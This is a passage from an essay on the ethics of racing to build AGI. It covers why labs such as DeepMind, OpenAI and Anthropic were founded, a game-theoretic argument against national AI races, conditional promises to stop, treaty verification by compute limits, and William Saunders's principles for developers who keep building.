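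People often answer this excuse by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned this way. Glover thinks the question achieves little, because an honest description of George's choice has to mention that somebody else will take the job if he doesn't. If every chemist in that position accepted, the same amount of research would get done. But with AI, the "somebody else" is usually another developer making the same excuse. Five companies may each build because the other four would. Each is right about the others, yet if all five had refused, none would have had a reason to build.

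### How the laboratories began

Several of the leading laboratories were founded partly because of this reasoning. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, was the first major company to aim at AGI, and Google bought it in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Musk already distrusted Google, partly because of his argument with Larry Page about whether machines should replace people.

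Dario Amodei and several colleagues then left OpenAI, partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk also fell out with OpenAI and founded xAI in 2023. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), he has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started another company, Safe Superintelligence.

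The founders may all have had good grounds for their distrust. But there are now at least five companies to worry about instead of one, and each gives the others a reason to hurry.

One episode supports the claim that rivals will go ahead anyway. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic's restraint didn't prevent the boom in chatbots. However, Anthropic had not offered to keep waiting if OpenAI waited too.

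Anthropic can also argue that its existence has made its rivals safer. After it published its scaling policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks. Such influence could justify adding another competitor if it were strong enough. In the invented example, it would have to remove nearly two-thirds of the rival's risk, and nobody knows whether these frameworks have reduced risk by close to that much.

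### The case against racing

Some American politicians and researchers make the same argument about countries, saying that the United States has to race to AGI because China will otherwise get there first and dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that racing is in no country's interest, including the likely winner's. Their argument is about national self-interest, but they think the same points also defeat the claim that a country morally ought to race.

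People who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. The table shows a country's score in each case, first as they see it and then with two changes that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make.

| What happens | Score according to supporters of racing | Revised score |
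|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 3 |
| The country races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 |

With the original scores, a country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). So both race and score 2 each, though each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a two-sided race because they think such a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. A hurried developer could lose control of its system. A country might use AGI to conquer others, or start a war to stop an enemy that seemed about to win. A race would also make safety research less useful. If AI progressed twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaced it. Safety tests would also do little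 good in a country that was unwilling to stop when they revealed a danger.

They lower the score for racing alone because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser without being many generations ahead, and because foreign spies could steal a finished model. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) likewise argues that going fast is not clearly good even for someone selfish.

Even with the revised scores, the argument depends on a further claim, that a country which races makes its rival more likely to race. If the rival holds back, a country now scores 3 whether or not it races, but if the rival races, the country scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So if its choice had no effect on the rival, a country with any doubt that the rival would hold back should still race.

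Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the scores to matter, but the scores can illustrate how strong this effect has to be. Suppose the rival has a 90% chance of racing if the country races. Racing then scores 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 on average. Holding back scores higher if it lowers the rival's chance of racing to below 60%. Agreements that reward both sides for holding back could strengthen the case.

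Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think any rival country is certain to race whatever happens, and they take no position on what a country should do if one were. In 2025 they argued that no true race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing fairly little in it and many companies still published their models. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still find that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They fear that the United States could provoke a race that it might lose, that might lead to war, or that might end with nobody in control of AI.

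Supporters of racing worry more about who wins. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Altman and Amodei have both argued that democracies need to develop AGI before authoritarian states do. Someone who thinks a dictatorship with AGI could rule the world forever may accept some risk of extinction to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues also cite Sarah Kreps, who argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between nuclear powers more stable. The fear of a permanent dictatorship is a serious reason to care who gets AGI first, but a weaker reason to hurry, because a democracy that rushes and loses control of its system won't protect anyone's freedom, and a stolen model would be just as useful to a dictator.

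The case against racing is harder to apply to companies than to countries. American developers are already racing one another, so they have little reason to worry about starting a race. But Congress can bind all of them at once, while no legislature can bind both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would take about six months to catch up. If that is right, American companies could slow down together for several months before any of them had to worry about China.

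### If only the scrupulous stop

The argument that a developer without a commitment is an unsafe steward may persuade only people with a conscience. If they then left the industry, less scrupulous people would build superintelligence without them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five companies are equally likely to finish first and that their systems would carry risks of 5%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The average risk is 11.6%. If the two safest companies close, the average for the other three is 15%. The closures lower the total risk only if they reduce the chance that any company finishes to less than about 77%. They might do so if the remaining companies felt less pressure, or if the closures alarmed legislators. But investors might also move their money to the remaining three.

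Glover would ask how a refusal affects other people. He describes "spirals", in which each person who acts makes others more likely to follow, as when people abandon a currency because they see others abandoning it. Coxon's resignation may have started a small spiral. Two former colleagues publicly backed it, and days later Amodei called for a slower pace. Nobody can show that the resignation influenced Amodei, and other departures have had much less effect. Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, including the head of its superintelligence alignment team, and the company carried on.

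A researcher might also say that one person's work is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about 100 armed bandits who steal the lunches of 100 villagers. They feel guilty, so the next time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead of one whole bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm. Similarly, if 100 researchers together bring a dangerous system 100 days closer, each is responsible for one day. This argument doesn't help when a company can replace whoever leaves with someone just as good, but skilled AI researchers are hard to replace.

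The steward argument doesn't require scrupulous people to leave, because they can also act on it by supporting a law that applies the same limits to every developer. A scrupulous developer that stays has to remain more careful than its rivals, or it loses its excuse for staying. The online material for *If Anyone Builds It* complains that observers grade Anthropic "on a curve", praising it for being more careful than other AI companies although no ordinary industry would tolerate such risks. If Anthropic's risk rose nearly to the level of its rivals', even this comparison would no longer help it.

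### Promising to stop if the others do

A developer that worries about its rivals can still promise to stop if they do, but such a promise has to avoid some traps.

The wording can make the promise useless. If five companies each say "we will stop once the others have stopped", all five can keep building forever without breaking their word. A promise that takes effect once all five have signed it avoids this problem.

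It also matters which developers the promise names. One obscure laboratory can block a promise that requires every developer in the world to sign, but if it names only the three leaders, the fourth may overtake them while they wait. The leaders could deal with this by promising to stop for as long as every developer outside the agreement is at least six months behind. They would then use their lead for safety research without having to give it up.

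Each signatory would still be tempted to keep building advanced AI in secret. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a country that breaks an agreement to hold back gains one point (4 instead of 3). A penalty of more than one point would remove the temptation if inspectors always caught cheats. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed two points. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore want both verification, to find out whether others are complying, and enforcement, to punish cheating. They admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement, though economic sanctions are one possibility. Countries could also threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but could escalate into nuclear war if sabotage failed and a country resorted to missiles.

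Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that shows what verification might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit some models had already exceeded by 2025. Inspectors would monitor training runs that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. They argue that this is feasible because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive chips and few companies can make them.

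They accept that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. People would lose some of the benefits of AI, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Governments don't yet have the will to sign it, and better training methods could eventually let developers build dangerous systems with fewer chips. But the draft answers the common objection that nobody could check whether rivals had stopped.

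A single company can make its conditional promise more believable before any treaty exists. It could give outside inspectors its computing records, tell investors what would happen to their money if it stopped, and write and rehearse a plan for shutting down training. A company that merely hoped its rivals would refuse to sign would have little reason to do any of this.

### What a developer owes in the meantime

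A developer might make a sincere offer that nobody accepts. If it then carries on because it thinks its rivals are worse, it still has duties to the people it endangers.

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, has proposed eight principles for people in this position. He arrived at them by imagining himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project and asking what would have stopped him from working on the bomb once his reason for building it no longer held. He wanted rules that would limit the damage if his judgement was wrong.

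Four of his principles are about racing. Developers should keep accurate information about how close their rivals are, and compare the harm of a rival's victory with the risks of the race itself. They should seriously try to find an alternative, and have an exit strategy that covers when and how they would stop. A developer could turn these into commitments by publishing its evidence about rivals and naming the findings that would make it withdraw.

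Saunders also thinks developers shouldn't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He first suggested that the benefits should perhaps be ten times the harms. A reader objected that this would prevent even honest and responsible developers from doing almost anything risky. Saunders then dropped that figure and suggested that a developer should be about 95% sure of doing more good than harm, after allowing for its own bias. Either standard is far stricter than requiring a developer to be slightly safer than its rival. A company that put its own risk at 14% and its rival's at 15% could not be 95% sure it was safer.

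Saunders's remaining principles are that developers should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can for risky decisions, avoid giving power to unaccountable people or organisations, and notice when they can no longer live up to their own principles. Critics replied that the public is often badly informed, and that a smaller group of trusted outsiders might judge a developer better. Saunders granted that he had been somewhat idealistic but still wanted developers to answer to more people than they do now.

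He applies this to what companies ask of legislators. The original version of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill proposed in 2024, would have set up a state body to oversee frontier models. Anthropic successfully argued for removing the body, saying that its mandate was too vague and that it might harm smaller developers. Saunders agreed that the body might have worked badly but thought Anthropic should have tried to improve or replace it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader demand in the material for *If Anyone Builds It*, writing that a company which thinks its rivals force it to continue "should be begging world leaders" to end the race. A developer that says it would prefer to stop, but opposes rules that would stop everyone, gives people reason to doubt that preference.

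A developer that wins the race to keep a worse one from winning would also have to decide how to use its power. Soares argues elsewhere that it should do as little as possible with it. He thinks a small group may one day have to act alone to prevent a catastrophe, because no competent worldwide body is managing the danger. But he doesn't think this would entitle the group to decide how everyone lives afterwards. He points out that we would now regard it as a tragedy if the Romans had imposed their morals on the world for ever, and that our descendants might feel the same if we imposed ours. He thinks the group should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger decisions to a process that lets people go on learning and changing their minds.

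Soares is optimistic that anyone able to align a superintelligence would also be wise enough to hand over power. That is doubtful, since technical skill and restraint are different qualities and people who gain great power often keep it. He also does not say who would choose the process. If the winning developer chose it, it would still decide much of the future alone. The developer could avoid this by agreeing on the process with outsiders before it starts to build, while they can still refuse.
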